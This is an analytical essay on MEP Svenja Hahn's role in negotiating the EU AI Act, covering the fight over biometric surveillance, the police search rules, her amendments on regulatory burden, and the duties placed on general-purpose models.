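# Svenja Hahn and the EU AI Act

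## Hahn's route to the AI Act negotiations

Svenja Hahn, a German politician from the liberal, pro-business Free Democratic Party (FDP), has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since 2019. She sits with Renew Europe, Parliament's liberal and centrist group, and represented it in negotiations on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. Hahn wanted tighter restrictions on the state, above all a ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces, and lighter duties for companies that build or use AI. She voted for Parliament's draft in committee in May 2023, abstained on the final law in March 2024, and helped negotiate its revision in 2026.

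Hahn's record is worth following because of that sequence. She had to judge the AI Act on both red tape and civil liberties, and those two concerns could easily lead to different conclusions.

Hahn comes from Hamburg. She holds a master's degree in media studies and worked in public relations at edding, the German maker of marker pens, according to *Svenja Hahn*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. She rose through European Liberal Youth (LYMEC), the youth wing of the ALDE Party, an alliance of European liberal parties. *Svenja Hahn*, a profile by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists her as LYMEC's press officer from 2014, vice-president from 2016 and president from 2018 to 2020, so she was still leading LYMEC during her first months in Parliament.

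Hahn was a first-term MEP when she negotiated the original AI Act, and most of her senior posts came later. She was a vice-president of the ALDE Party from 2022 to 2024 and became Renew's coordinator in the internal market committee in 2024, according to *Svenja Hahn MEP* by IPAC, a network of legislators concerned with China. Delegates elected her president of the ALDE Party in October 2024 for a two-year term (ALDE Party, 2024), so she was leading a European party when she helped revise the Act. They re-elected her in Vienna on 4 July 2026 (Devereux, 2026, *Newly elected ALDE Party Bureau ready to get to work*). In May 2025 the FDP's congress made her a federal vice-president of the party, alongside Henning Höne and Wolfgang Kubicki, according to ALDE Party's *FDP Congress marks new chapter and confirms new leadership*.

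### The law under negotiation

Under the AI Act, the duties attached to a system depend mainly on what people use it for. There are four tiers:

- Some practices are illegal. Social scoring is one: rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in some unrelated setting because of the score.
- High-risk systems are legal but come with requirements. A company that sells software for sorting job applications has to test and document it, manage its risks and design it so that a human can oversee it.
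- A few systems carry duties of openness only. The provider of a chatbot has to make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine.
- Everything else, such as a spam filter, faces almost no new obligations.

(General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have their own chapter, which the Commission's original proposal did not contain.)

Hahn's campaign against biometric surveillance was about which uses belong in the top tier. Her case for lighter rules was largely about how many uses fall into the second tier, high-risk, and how much work that label creates for a small company.

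Two committees shared the file in Parliament, because the Act is part product-safety law and part fundamental-rights law. The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) handles product rules, and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) handles policing and privacy. The main dates are these:

- April 2021: the European Commission proposes the Act.
- December 2021: Parliament settles, after months of argument over competence, that IMCO and LIBE will lead jointly.
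- December 2022: the Council, where the national governments sit, agrees its position.
- 11 May 2023: IMCO and LIBE adopt Parliament's draft. Renew Europe (2023) welcomed it as a text that would prohibit facial recognition in public places.
- June 2023: the full Parliament confirms the draft as its negotiating position.
- December 2023: Parliament, Council and Commission reach a deal.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament approves the final text. The Council follows in May.
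- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force. Its duties begin in stages, with the bans first, in February 2025.

### What a shadow rapporteur can do

Hahn's title throughout was shadow rapporteur for IMCO, and Renew Europe (2024) still used it on the day of the final vote. The title sounds grander, or at least vaguer, than the job, and how much of the Act she should be credited with depends on what the job allowed her to do.

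For each law, a committee appoints a rapporteur. Under Parliament's rules of procedure (European Parliament, 2025), the rapporteur prepares the committee's report and presents it to the full chamber. Every other political group can name a shadow rapporteur to follow the file on its behalf. Members mostly volunteer for this role rather than being assigned it by group leaders. A shadow can propose amendments, negotiate compromise wording with the rapporteur and the other shadows, and tell colleagues in the group how to vote. She cannot write the report or block it, and the rapporteur can disregard her objections if there is a majority without her group.

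Renew was usually harder to ignore than that. HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, a breakdown of a May 2022 vote, lists 102 of the 705 members under Renew. The two largest groups, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, together had 322, 31 short of an absolute majority. They needed a partner, and Renew was an obvious one. This gave a Renew negotiator real leverage, but only as long as the group stood behind her.

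A shadow also takes part in the trilogues, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text. EPRS (2025), Parliament's research service, notes that the negotiating team originally did not include the shadows. Parltrack, a site that follows Parliament's files, reproduces a 2012 version of the rule, which requires the team to include at least the shadow from each group. Under that version, the rapporteur leads the team and a committee chair or vice-chair presides.

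The team has to report back to its committee, but EPRS points out that the rules do not provide for publishing the content of the talks. This makes it hard to assess Hahn's role. Evidence of what she pressed for and gave up in the talks comes largely from statements by her and her group, who both had an interest in claiming successes. Votes and published drafts are better evidence, but there are fewer of them.

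Her position was also unusual because a member of her own group was already leading the negotiations. Two committees shared the Act, so it had two co-rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew, for LIBE. Tudorache helped draft Parliament's text and then had to defend it, including the parts that other groups had won. Hahn's task was narrower and in some ways freer, because she spoke for the liberals in IMCO, where Benifei was drafting, and nobody expected her to represent Parliament as a whole.

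The arrangement gave Renew influence in both committees. It probably had both an advantage and a drawback for Hahn, since a colleague leading the negotiations could promote her ideas, but the group might also follow that colleague instead of her. The latter is roughly what happened in March 2024, when Renew celebrated the law and Hahn abstained.

### The special committee on AI

Hahn and Tudorache had already worked together on AI before either had a formal role on the Act. In June 2020 Parliament voted by 574 to 41, with 72 abstentions, to create a Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA). The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* gave it 33 members and an initial term of 12 months. Its members were to study how AI would affect the economy, what stood in the way of companies using it, and what other countries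 were doing, and then give the standing committees a set of long-term goals. AIDA could make recommendations but could not legislate. Its members chose Tudorache as chair by acclamation at their first meeting, according to the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*.

Hahn was Renew's coordinator on AIDA, which made her the group's main spokesperson there and the organiser of its members and votes. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted the committee's final report, and Andrus Ansip, a former prime minister of Estonia, was Renew's shadow rapporteur on it (Renew Europe, 2022). It would be a stretch to treat the report as Hahn's programme, but she endorsed it and said that its main points should go into the AI Act, so it is a fair guide to what she was willing to support at the time.

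Much of the report is about Europe falling behind. In the text of the European Parliament (2022), members put the EU's share of annual equity investment in AI and blockchain at 7%, against more than 80% for the United States and China together. They added that only 7% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2020. Their advice on legislation followed from that diagnosis. They wanted:

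- rules in proportion to the risk of a particular use, with strict safeguards for high-risk uses and often only transparency duties for the rest;
- a definition of AI that took its cue from the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies (the final Act's definition stays close to the OECD's);
- no unnecessary paperwork for start-ups, smaller firms and researchers, and free guidance on how to comply;
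- regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them.

In his draft, Voss also preferred a board of national authorities to "an expensive new European agency for AI", according to Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss’ report adopted in European Parliament committee*.

These positions are consistent with Hahn's later arguments about regulatory burden, but the same report also supports many measures that a company would consider burdensome. Members said that developers of high-risk systems should keep secure logs and, where relevant, build in "stop buttons". They thought outside assessment of products could be useful. They also wanted high-risk AI to be subject to compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which an injured person would not have to prove fault. The most deregulatory line, that "only high-risk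 AI applications need to be strictly regulated", comes from the explanatory statement, which the rapporteur is responsible for and members do not vote on.

The report is more guarded about surveillance than Hahn was. It says that using AI to acquire biometric data could harm or benefit both individuals and the public. It also warns that some AI technologies make mass surveillance possible, and condemns European companies that sell authoritarian governments biometric systems that would be illegal to use in the EU.

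AIDA adopted the report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Hahn voted in favour, as did Tudorache, Benifei and Voss, according to the roll call in the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022). Both votes against came from The Left, and the abstentions from the two groups furthest to the right. The full Parliament adopted the report on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. Renew's members voted 95 to 1 in favour.

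The wide margin was easy to reach because the resolution was not binding and was broad enough for a liberal to find support for sandboxes in it and a Social Democrat to find support for liability rules. Hahn's comment was equally broad. In Renew Europe's *European Parliament endorses Roadmap to make the EU an Artificial Intelligence leader* (2022), she said the AI Act had to foster innovation, support start-ups and smaller firms, guarantee civil rights and protect consumers. Nobody in the majority would have disagreed with these aims, and differences appeared only when they had to be combined in a legal text.

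### The Reuters interview of March 2022

By the day of the committee vote, Hahn was already one of the MEPs working on a compromise over the AI Act, and she thought the bill would gain from some of AIDA's ideas. "There should be a general positive approach towards artificial intelligence," she told Foo of Reuters that day, in *EU rules must focus on AI benefits not curbs, lawmaker says*, complaining that some people dwelt on restrictions and prohibitions instead of the benefits. The Commission's proposal at that point included fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

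Hahn wanted to improve the Commission's definition of AI and its types of risk, which was close to what AIDA had just recommended. She also wanted the regulation to be "innovation friendly" and to leave out other matters, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. She also told Foo that she favoured banning biometric surveillance and social scoring.

Hahn held both positions more than a year before Parliament had a draft, and at first they seem to conflict. She wanted privacy law kept out of the AI Act, but she also wanted the Act to contain a ban that people support largely for the sake of privacy. The two positions are easiest to reconcile for police use. The GDPR does not cover police work, which falls under a separate directive, so a ban on police scanning faces in a crowd would not duplicate it. They are harder to reconcile for companies, because the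 GDPR already forbids most processing of biometric data to identify people, with exceptions, and a ban in the AI Act would overlap with that. Foo covers the bans in a single sentence, which does not specify whom they should bind or what exceptions Hahn would accept. The negotiators later fought hardest over exceptions for the police.

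## Biometric surveillance in public spaces

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing camera images, usually of their faces, with a database. Police can do it live ("real-time" use) or later, on recordings ("post" use). The AI Act treats real-time use much more strictly than post use. Hahn often didn't distinguish between the two when she spoke of biometric surveillance, so it matters which one she had in mind in each claim.

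### The argument over a ban

Hahn gave her reasons most fully at an event in the European Parliament, while members were still working on their draft. *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, the Pirate Party MEP who moderated the event, records her remarks. She said that China, Iran and Russia used AI for repression and total surveillance, and that everyone in the EU claimed to see that as a red line. She worried about European governments using the same tools for reasons they considered good. "We cannot take for granted that our democracies are forever there," she said, adding that some EU countries were already working against democratic principles.

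After the committee vote in May 2023, Hahn made the same point more briefly, telling ALDE Party (2023) that facial recognition for surveillance, as practised in China, "has no place in a liberal democracy".

The case against a complete ban is strongest for a single search. Suppose a child disappeared from a railway station ten minutes ago. Police would need a live search to see where she is now, because recordings show only where she was. An officer at the exit with a photograph would be doing the same job more slowly, and nobody proposes to ban that. A complete ban would prevent the live search even if a judge thought it justified. When 40 MEPs asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a ban, she relied on cases like this, pointing to missing children and criminal suspects, according to Patrick Breyer's *AI proposal*. National governments added terrorism, and by September 2022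 some also wanted live searches to prevent substantial threats to critical infrastructure, as Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reported.

In one of his two replies, Breyer put the rate of false positives at up to 99%. A system can easily reach that figure if it means the share of alerts that are wrong. If cameras scan 100,000 people in a day, one of whom is on the wanted list, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one. About 99% of its alerts will then be wrong, even though it judges 99.9% of faces correctly.

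Patrick Breyer also replied that the police are always looking for someone. In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, he counted over 6,000 people under European arrest warrants for the offences that would justify a live biometric search. Each search might be narrow, but together they could give the police a reason to keep the cameras running everywhere.

Better software would reduce false alarms, but it would not address Hahn's objection to the power that the technology gives a government. Her comparison with China doesn't seem to be the strongest part of her argument, because a single search approved by a judge is very different from Chinese practice. Her point about institutions is harder to answer. Cameras and databases that can find a missing child can also find people who went to a demonstration, and a judge's approval protects those people only as long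 as the judge is independent.

However, a government that has captured its courts may not respect an EU ban either, and the AI Act exempts national security anyway. In November 2024, Hahn was one of 17 MEPs behind *Clarification of Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues, 2024), which asked the Commission how it would stop governments from using national security claims to get round the safeguards, for instance with cameras outside schools.

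### How Renew came to back a ban

Parliament was leaning towards a ban by October 2021, when members adopted a non-binding resolution against police use of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. The vote was 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*. Tudorache, Renew's lead negotiator, still thought that year that prohibition was the wrong approach.

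The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained a partial ban. *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, lists three gaps. The ban covered live searches but not recordings, applied to the police but not to councils or supermarkets, and had wide exceptions. In June 2022, 177 MEPs from six of the seven political groups tabled amendments to strengthen it. Only 24 wanted to close all three gaps, though some signed for their whole group. Another 18 wanted to ban live searches by anyone, without exceptions, but did not extend the ban to recordings.

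Tudorache had by then moved to this narrower position, while Benifei wanted the full ban. EDRi does not say which of the two positions Hahn supported. Three EPP members wanted to classify the technology as high-risk and leave it legal. Fourteen MEPs, including both EPP shadow rapporteurs, accepted a ban in principle but wanted it looser.

By September 2022 Renew had joined the Greens and the Social Democrats in supporting a ban. "In my group, there is a majority that supports this idea of a ban," Tudorache told Politico, according to Biometric Update. He argued that police exemptions would be very difficult to control, and did not credit the change to Hahn or anyone else. His argument is more practical than Hahn's, and may have been easier to accept for colleagues who did not see European police as a threat to democracy.

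Hahn's party also supported her position. The FDP's November 2021 agreement to govern Germany with the Social Democrats and Greens stated that EU law must rule out biometric recognition in public spaces, as Biometric Update's *Incoming German gov backs EU ban on AI public facial recognition* reported. In January 2023 the FDP's members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, repeated this in FDP-Bundestagsfraktion's *Positionspapier der Freien Demokraten im Deutschen Bundestag* (2023). They wanted the government to argue for it "even more clearly", which suggests that they were not fully satisfied with the government, even though their party was part of it.

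Conservatives in Parliament pushed until the end for wider use of biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote*, but Parliament's draft kept the ban on live biometric identification in public spaces, which applied to everyone without exceptions. Police could still search recordings after a serious crime if a judge approved first. Hahn welcomed a "ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces", which accurately described the rule on live identification but made the rule on recordings sound stricter than it was.

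The rule went through five main versions:

| Version | Live searches | Searches of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Illegal for police, with exceptions for victims, imminent threats and suspects of listed crimes | Legal, as a high-risk use |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Illegal for everyone | Legal only for police, for serious crimes, with a judge's prior approval |
| Council's offer, December 2023 | Legal for police in listed cases, with a judge's approval | Legal, as a high-risk use; users notify the authorities |
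| Deal as announced, December 2023 | Legal for police in listed cases, with court approval | Legal for police searching for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes |
| Adopted law, 2024 | Legal for police in listed cases, with approval from a judge or an independent authority | Legal for police in any criminal investigation; most searches need approval |

### The December 2023 deal and the claim about Germany

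In November 2023 Parliament was already considering limited live searches in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The Council's offer, whose text Henning published in *The Member States' Wish List* for the German news site netzpolitik.org, then went well beyond face searches for suspects. It would have let the police use biometrics to sort people by race, religion or political opinion where that had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. Henning adds that Tudorache seems to have supported the Council's demands for a time, before Parliament's negotiators agreed on a list of counter-demands. Parliament appears to have won on sorting by race and religion, but it gave way on the complete ban.

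In her statement after the deal, Hahn presented this as a partial success (Reuters, 2023). She said the negotiators had prevented biometric mass surveillance, but that a complete ban on real-time identification had been impossible "against the massive headwind from the member states". She had warned of this at Breyer's event, where she asked campaigners to press their own governments. She also said member states wanted to use the technology "as unregulated as possible" and that "only the German government had called for a ban".

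Hahn's remark about regulation is unfair to the Council on live searches. The Council offered to allow them only for victims, serious threats and suspects of 19 kinds of crime carrying a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police would have needed an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and a judge's approval, which they could request up to 48 hours late in an emergency. Hahn was closer to the truth on searches of recordings, for which the Council wanted high-risk rules and a notification to the authorities but no approval.

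The claim about Germany is roughly right for live searches, with several qualifications. Klaus Meyer-Cabri, an official in the German Justice Ministry, told members of parliament five days after the deal that Germany had always argued for a ban on real-time identification and that there had been no majority in the Council for a strict one. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023) records this. It supports the picture of Germany in a minority, though it doesn't establish that Germany was alone. Belgium and Slovakia had voiced support for a ban in 2021. Austria objected that the exceptions went too far to fit its understanding of proportionate interference with fundamental rights, according to epicenter.works' *Keine Echtzeit-Überwachung durch KI im öffentlichen Raum*, a paper by an Austrian digital rights group. (Wanting narrower exceptions is not the same as wanting none,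 so Austria does not refute Hahn.)

Germany's position was also weaker than her remark suggests. In December 2022 it voted for the Council's common position, which allowed live searches, and attached a statement asking for improvements. It did not want a ban on searching recordings. The Bundesregierung (2023), the German federal government, said in a written answer in August 2023 that EU law should leave room for such searches, for example when police evaluate evidence. It denied breaking the coalition agreement, which it read as rejecting biometric recording "for surveillance purposes". The FDP's own paper had made no such distinction between live and recorded images. Hahn therefore could not count on the German government's support on the question that was about to divide her from the Council.

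### The protest of January 2024

The negotiators reached a political agreement in December, but nobody outside the talks had a complete legal text, and Meyer-Cabri told the Bundestag that he was still waiting for one. The Spanish presidency of the Council had a draft ready by 22 December, and in January Hahn protested that it departed from the deal. She called the departure "unspeakable", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024). In Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, she objected that police could use facial recognition on recordings without court approval, and warned of a "disproportionate use of biometric identification technology" otherwise known only from authoritarian states such as China.

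Hahn told netzpolitik.org that the draft did not make clear when footage stopped being live, so police might search a recording only minutes old. She also said it no longer contained a list of crimes, so police could use facial recognition even for minor administrative offences. *EU*, an explainer by Bodoky (2024) for the online shop Galaxus, reports both points.

Her complaint that the text had changed is well supported. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* had reported in December that recordings could be searched only for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes. Breyer pointed out that the new draft fell short of Parliament's press release. In La Quadrature du Net's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, the campaign coalition Reclaim Your Face wrote that Spanish negotiators had promised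 no substantive changes after 8 December. The coalition said that governments, reportedly led by France, then forced Parliament to agree to delete the limit to serious cross-border crimes. If so, Parliament's lead negotiators accepted the change, and the Council did not simply make it without their knowledge.

It is less clear that the deal had promised a judge's approval in every case. Meyer-Cabri had heard that the requirement would extend to recordings, but he also mentioned wording about "other authorities", which he attributed to other countries' legal systems. The later draft therefore probably did not introduce the option of going to an authority other than a court.

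### Two police searches under the adopted law

Police in a German city might, for example, know who carried out an armed robbery and think he will pass through the main station tonight. They would want to use the station's cameras to search for his face live.

1. Germany must have passed a law that permits such searches. The AI Act does not require any country to allow them.
2. The crime must qualify. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, it has to appear in Annex II of the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Armed robbery is one of the 16 entries in the annex. The Council's December list also had arson, computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods, which the final version leaves out.
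3. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve the search and limit it to what is strictly necessary in time, place and persons. In an emergency the police can start at once, but they have to request approval within 24 hours, as Pratesi and Straccia, in *Prohibited AI Practices*, explain. The Council had wanted 48.
4. If the answer is no, they must stop immediately and delete the data. Even with approval, they can't arrest the man solely because the software reports a match. Both rules are in the recital that DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces.

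If the man had shoplifted a bottle of perfume instead, the search would fail at step 2.

If a shop's camera recorded an unknown woman taking the perfume yesterday, and the police want to compare her face with their photo database, Article 26(10) applies. It covers investigations of any "criminal offence", with no list of offences and no minimum sentence. Normally the police would need approval, either in advance or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority (European Commission, *Article 26*) or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court (myctrl.tools, *Article 26.10*). But there is an exception for "the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts". The recording shows her taking the bottle, so the police can probably run this search without approval.

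Once the police have her name, they may want to search a week of recordings from nearby stations to find out where she goes. They now need approval, because this is a targeted search for a suspect. The search must also be strictly necessary for investigating this particular theft, and a sensible judge might well refuse it.

Hahn was right about petty crime. Article 26(10), as adopted, lets police use facial recognition on recordings to investigate a theft or graffiti. It has no list of offences, so its reach depends on what each country treats as a crime. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi gave the example of abortion in Poland. Hahn's claim about administrative offences, however, goes too far, at least in countries that keep them separate from criminal law. There, the article gives police no basis for using facial recognition to pursue a parking fine.

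"Without court approval" is partly right. The first identification of a suspect, which may well be the search that detectives want most often, needs no approval, and a country can let an administrative authority decide on other searches instead of a court. But the phrase is misleading as a description of the whole article, since most other targeted searches need approval from one or the other. The Council's December offer had no such requirement, so Parliament gained something. Karen Melchior, who negotiated for Renew in the legal affairs committee, made the opposite mistake. She wrote in *AI Act* that the negotiators had closed the loopholes and that police must have a mandate before using tracking. Police can start a search before they have approval, and they never need it for a first identification.

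The law partly addresses the reasonable worry about footage that is minutes old. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a search counts as real-time if it happens "without significant delay", and that police cannot escape the ban by adding a short artificial pause. Another recital warns against using the rules on recordings to get round those on live searches. None of these passages specifies a number of minutes. A submission to the Bundestag similarly complained that the Act does not define when a live recording ends if the video stream remains online after an event. The courts will probably have to settle the question.

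The AI Act does not itself authorise these searches, though Hahn's language could also give that impression. It sets minimum limits, and police still need a legal basis in national law. Governments can set stricter rules for both live searches and searches of recordings, as the European Commission told the Bundestag. This may give a German liberal some comfort, but it hardly addresses Hahn's original fear about countries whose governments would not want stricter rules.

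The ban on live searches, with its exceptions, already applies, but the rules on searching recordings do not yet apply. Those rules are in Article 26(10), which is among the duties for high-risk systems. The 2026 revision postponed these duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Until then, any duty to get approval for searching recordings has to come from other law.

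## Innovation, regulatory burden and general-purpose AI

Hahn argued for lighter rules on the grounds that most AI is harmless. In *The Parliamentary View* (2022), an interview with the German internet industry association eco, she cited a streaming app's song suggestions as an example of everyday AI. She called overregulation of harmless uses "the biggest killer of innovation", wanted "narrow framework laws", and accused the left of trying to regulate AI down to the smallest detail. In an early statement in the Consumer Choice Center's *Live Event with MEP Svenja Hahn*, she had asked for legal certainty and less red tape, but she also wanted lawmakers to close loopholes in existing law.

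Few politicians favour red tape, so Hahn's amendments are better evidence of what she wanted. Parltrack's *363 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists those she tabled in March and June 2022. At least some were probably joint. Tudorache's Parltrack list has 361 amendments and opens with the same two, and Hahn's contains several near-duplicates. She was willing to sign the amendments, but did not necessarily come up with all of them herself.

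### A narrow definition of AI

The Act's definition of AI determines which software it applies to. The Commission's proposal covered software built with any technique on a list that included machine learning, expert systems (which reason from human-written rules), and statistical and optimisation methods. Hahn's amendments deleted every technique except machine learning and brought the rest of the definition closer to the OECD's.

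Suppose a benefits office decides claims with an expert system built on a few hundred handwritten rules. The office would be using AI under the Commission's list but not under Hahn's definition. Excluding such systems makes sense if the main danger comes from systems whose behaviour nobody specified, but a claimant loses the same money whichever technique produced the mistake. The exclusion also fits badly with Hahn's view that duties should depend on how a system is used, because her definition would have left out some systems because of their technique alone.

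The adopted Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. It does not include a list of techniques. The definition is close to the OECD's wording from November 2023. After the final vote, Renew Europe reported that Hahn considered this similarity a success because it made the law internationally compatible.

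Hahn got the compatibility she wanted but only part of the narrowing, because the OECD's definition is not especially narrow. Hacker (2023) objected in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* that it describes software in general. Excel's sum function has an objective, an input and an output, so only the word "infers" could exclude it. A recital in the Act narrows the definition by excluding systems that merely execute rules defined by people, but it keeps systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, which would include many of the expert systems that Hahn wanted to leave out.

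### High-risk status by use

Under the Commission's proposal, any system intended for a use on a list, such as sorting job applications, was high-risk. Hahn's amendments would have turned this into a case-by-case test:

1. The list would name "critical areas" instead of high-risk systems.
2. A provider working in one of those areas would assess its own system. It would have to consider possible harms and how likely they were, but also the benefits, whether the harms could be reversed and how autonomously the system worked.
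3. The system would be high-risk only if significant harm was likely. The amendments defined this as material harm of exceptional severity, for example because it was hard to reverse.
4. Even then, the provider would have to meet the requirements only in a way proportionate to the risks it had found.

This would have spared a company whose software only checks that applicants have attached a CV. But the company would be judging itself, with a strong financial interest in the answer. The threshold was also high. A biased system can unfairly reject thousands of people while rarely doing exceptional harm to any one of them.

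The adopted law also lets providers assess themselves, but it treats a system on the list as high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares a human's assessment. The provider has to document its reasoning, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The CV checker would probably be exempt, but software that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics would still be high-risk. Hahn could fairly claim progress on risk classification, since the Commission's original proposal had no such exception.

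Hahn lost on one smaller point. The Commission's proposal exempted credit-scoring systems that small providers built for their own use, and her amendments would have extended this to medium-sized firms. The final law has no exemption for either.

### Sandboxes and relief for small firms

The Commission's proposal allowed but did not require countries to set up regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials that AIDA had also recommended. Hahn called stronger sandboxes a priority, and her amendments on them were unusually detailed, even specifying a single EU portal and separate sandboxes for physical products and stand-alone software. Under her proposals, start-ups could have completed their conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements, in a sandbox at much lower cost. Regulators could not have fined participants who followed their recommendations.

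The adopted law requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with others, and gives small firms priority access, generally free of charge. It protects participants from fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for damage to other people. Authorities must consider a company's sandbox results in its conformity assessment, but the results don't replace the assessment.

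This is much of what Hahn asked for, but it may not solve the problem small firms care about most. Jörg Bienert is president of the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies. In the association's *EU AI Act* (2023), he said that sandboxes alone did not address developers' and investors' concerns about getting from testing to the market.

Her other amendments for small firms were more modest. The Commission already wanted to give small providers advice, lower assessment fees and priority access to sandboxes, and Hahn mainly sought to extend these to medium-sized firms. She also wanted simpler documentation and help for small firms in setting technical standards. The adopted law contains versions of all of these measures.

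For prohibited practices, the Commission proposed a maximum fine of €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Hahn proposed €20 million or 4%, with a rate of 3% for small and medium-sized firms, even though the prohibited practices included the surveillance she wanted to ban. The final Act raised the maximum to €35 million or 7%, but small and medium-sized firms face whichever amount is lower. For a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum therefore fell from €30 million in the Commission's proposal to €140,000 in the final Act.

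### No duplication of data protection law

Hahn told eco that politicians from various camps kept trying to use the AI Act to regulate things that other laws already covered. She wanted the Act to deal only with what was specific to AI. Her amendments would have let companies that use high-risk systems rely partly on the impact assessments they already prepare under the GDPR. Providers would not have had to report an incident under the Act if another law already required a report, and the Commission would have been asked to look for overlaps with sector rules.

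In Science Media Center's *AI Act Endspurt* (2024), an expert at a January briefing shared Hahn's concern, saying that legislators had not properly coordinated the Act with the rules on medical devices, banking and insurance, and that this created needless bureaucracy. The final law adopts some of Hahn's approach to data protection. Public bodies and some companies must assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, but they can build on an existing GDPR assessment.

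One amendment would have exempted companies from explaining how an AI reached a particular result if the GDPR required them to tell people about the automated decision. This would have done more than remove duplication, because it would have reduced what people could learn about decisions affecting them, and no other law would have made up for it. The adopted Act instead gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in many high-risk decisions.

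### Models without a fixed purpose

All of these rules assume that the provider has chosen an intended purpose for its system. A large language model has no single intended purpose. One company can build a recipe app on it while another uses the same model to rank job applicants. If lawmakers regulate only the finished products, the model's maker may have no obligations. If they classify the model as high-risk because somebody could use it for hiring, the recipe app's supplier has to meet requirements written for hiring software.

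Hahn proposed a solution before ChatGPT came out. Under her amendments, a general-purpose system would have no intended purpose until someone adapted it to one. Whoever adapted and sold it would become the provider, with all a provider's duties. Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes her first version, from March 2022, which required the original maker only to pass on essential information, without giving up trade secrets. By June she had added that the maker must also meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

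In May 2023 Hahn told the ALDE Party that, after liberal pressure, Parliament was focusing on "quality standards instead of bans or blanket high-risk classifications" for systems like ChatGPT. The phrase "quality standards" understated Parliament's rules, which were binding on the makers of all foundation models, then the term for large general-purpose models, and required them, among other things, to test their models and reduce risks. Hahn had therefore accepted heavier duties for model makers than she had proposed a year earlier, while keeping the models out of the high-risk tier.

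### The November 2023 deadlock

The Council and Parliament then discussed stricter duties for the most powerful models. They did not reach agreement on 24 October, and a Spanish draft of 5 November with special requirements for "high impact" models did not win a majority, according to GÖRG's *KI Verordnung Durchbruch beim Trilog* (2023). On 9 November, Germany, France and Italy rejected comprehensive rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended that day's meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*.

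The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. In their joint paper, summarised in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, they argued that the risk lay in how AI is applied, not in the technology. Parliament rejected the idea, and the shadow rapporteurs cancelled a meeting on 20 November, according to Table.Media. A week later, the negotiators again ended talks without progress, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported.

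Hahn was in an awkward position. She was one of Parliament's negotiators and had praised its draft. But her party, the FDP, which was part of the German government, wanted lighter requirements and dropped its objections to the final deal only in January 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Germany announces support for agreement on AI Act*.

It is unclear whether she supported the joint paper. Her 2022 amendments were based on the same premise, that risk depends on the application, but they would have imposed binding technical duties on model makers, whereas the three governments wanted only a code of conduct. Her documented position was therefore between theirs and Parliament's.

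### The resulting duties

The December 2023 deal kept binding rules, in two tiers:

- Makers of all general-purpose models have to document them, give companies that build on them information about what they can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are largely exempt from the first two duties.
- Makers of models with "systemic risk" also have to evaluate them, test them by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

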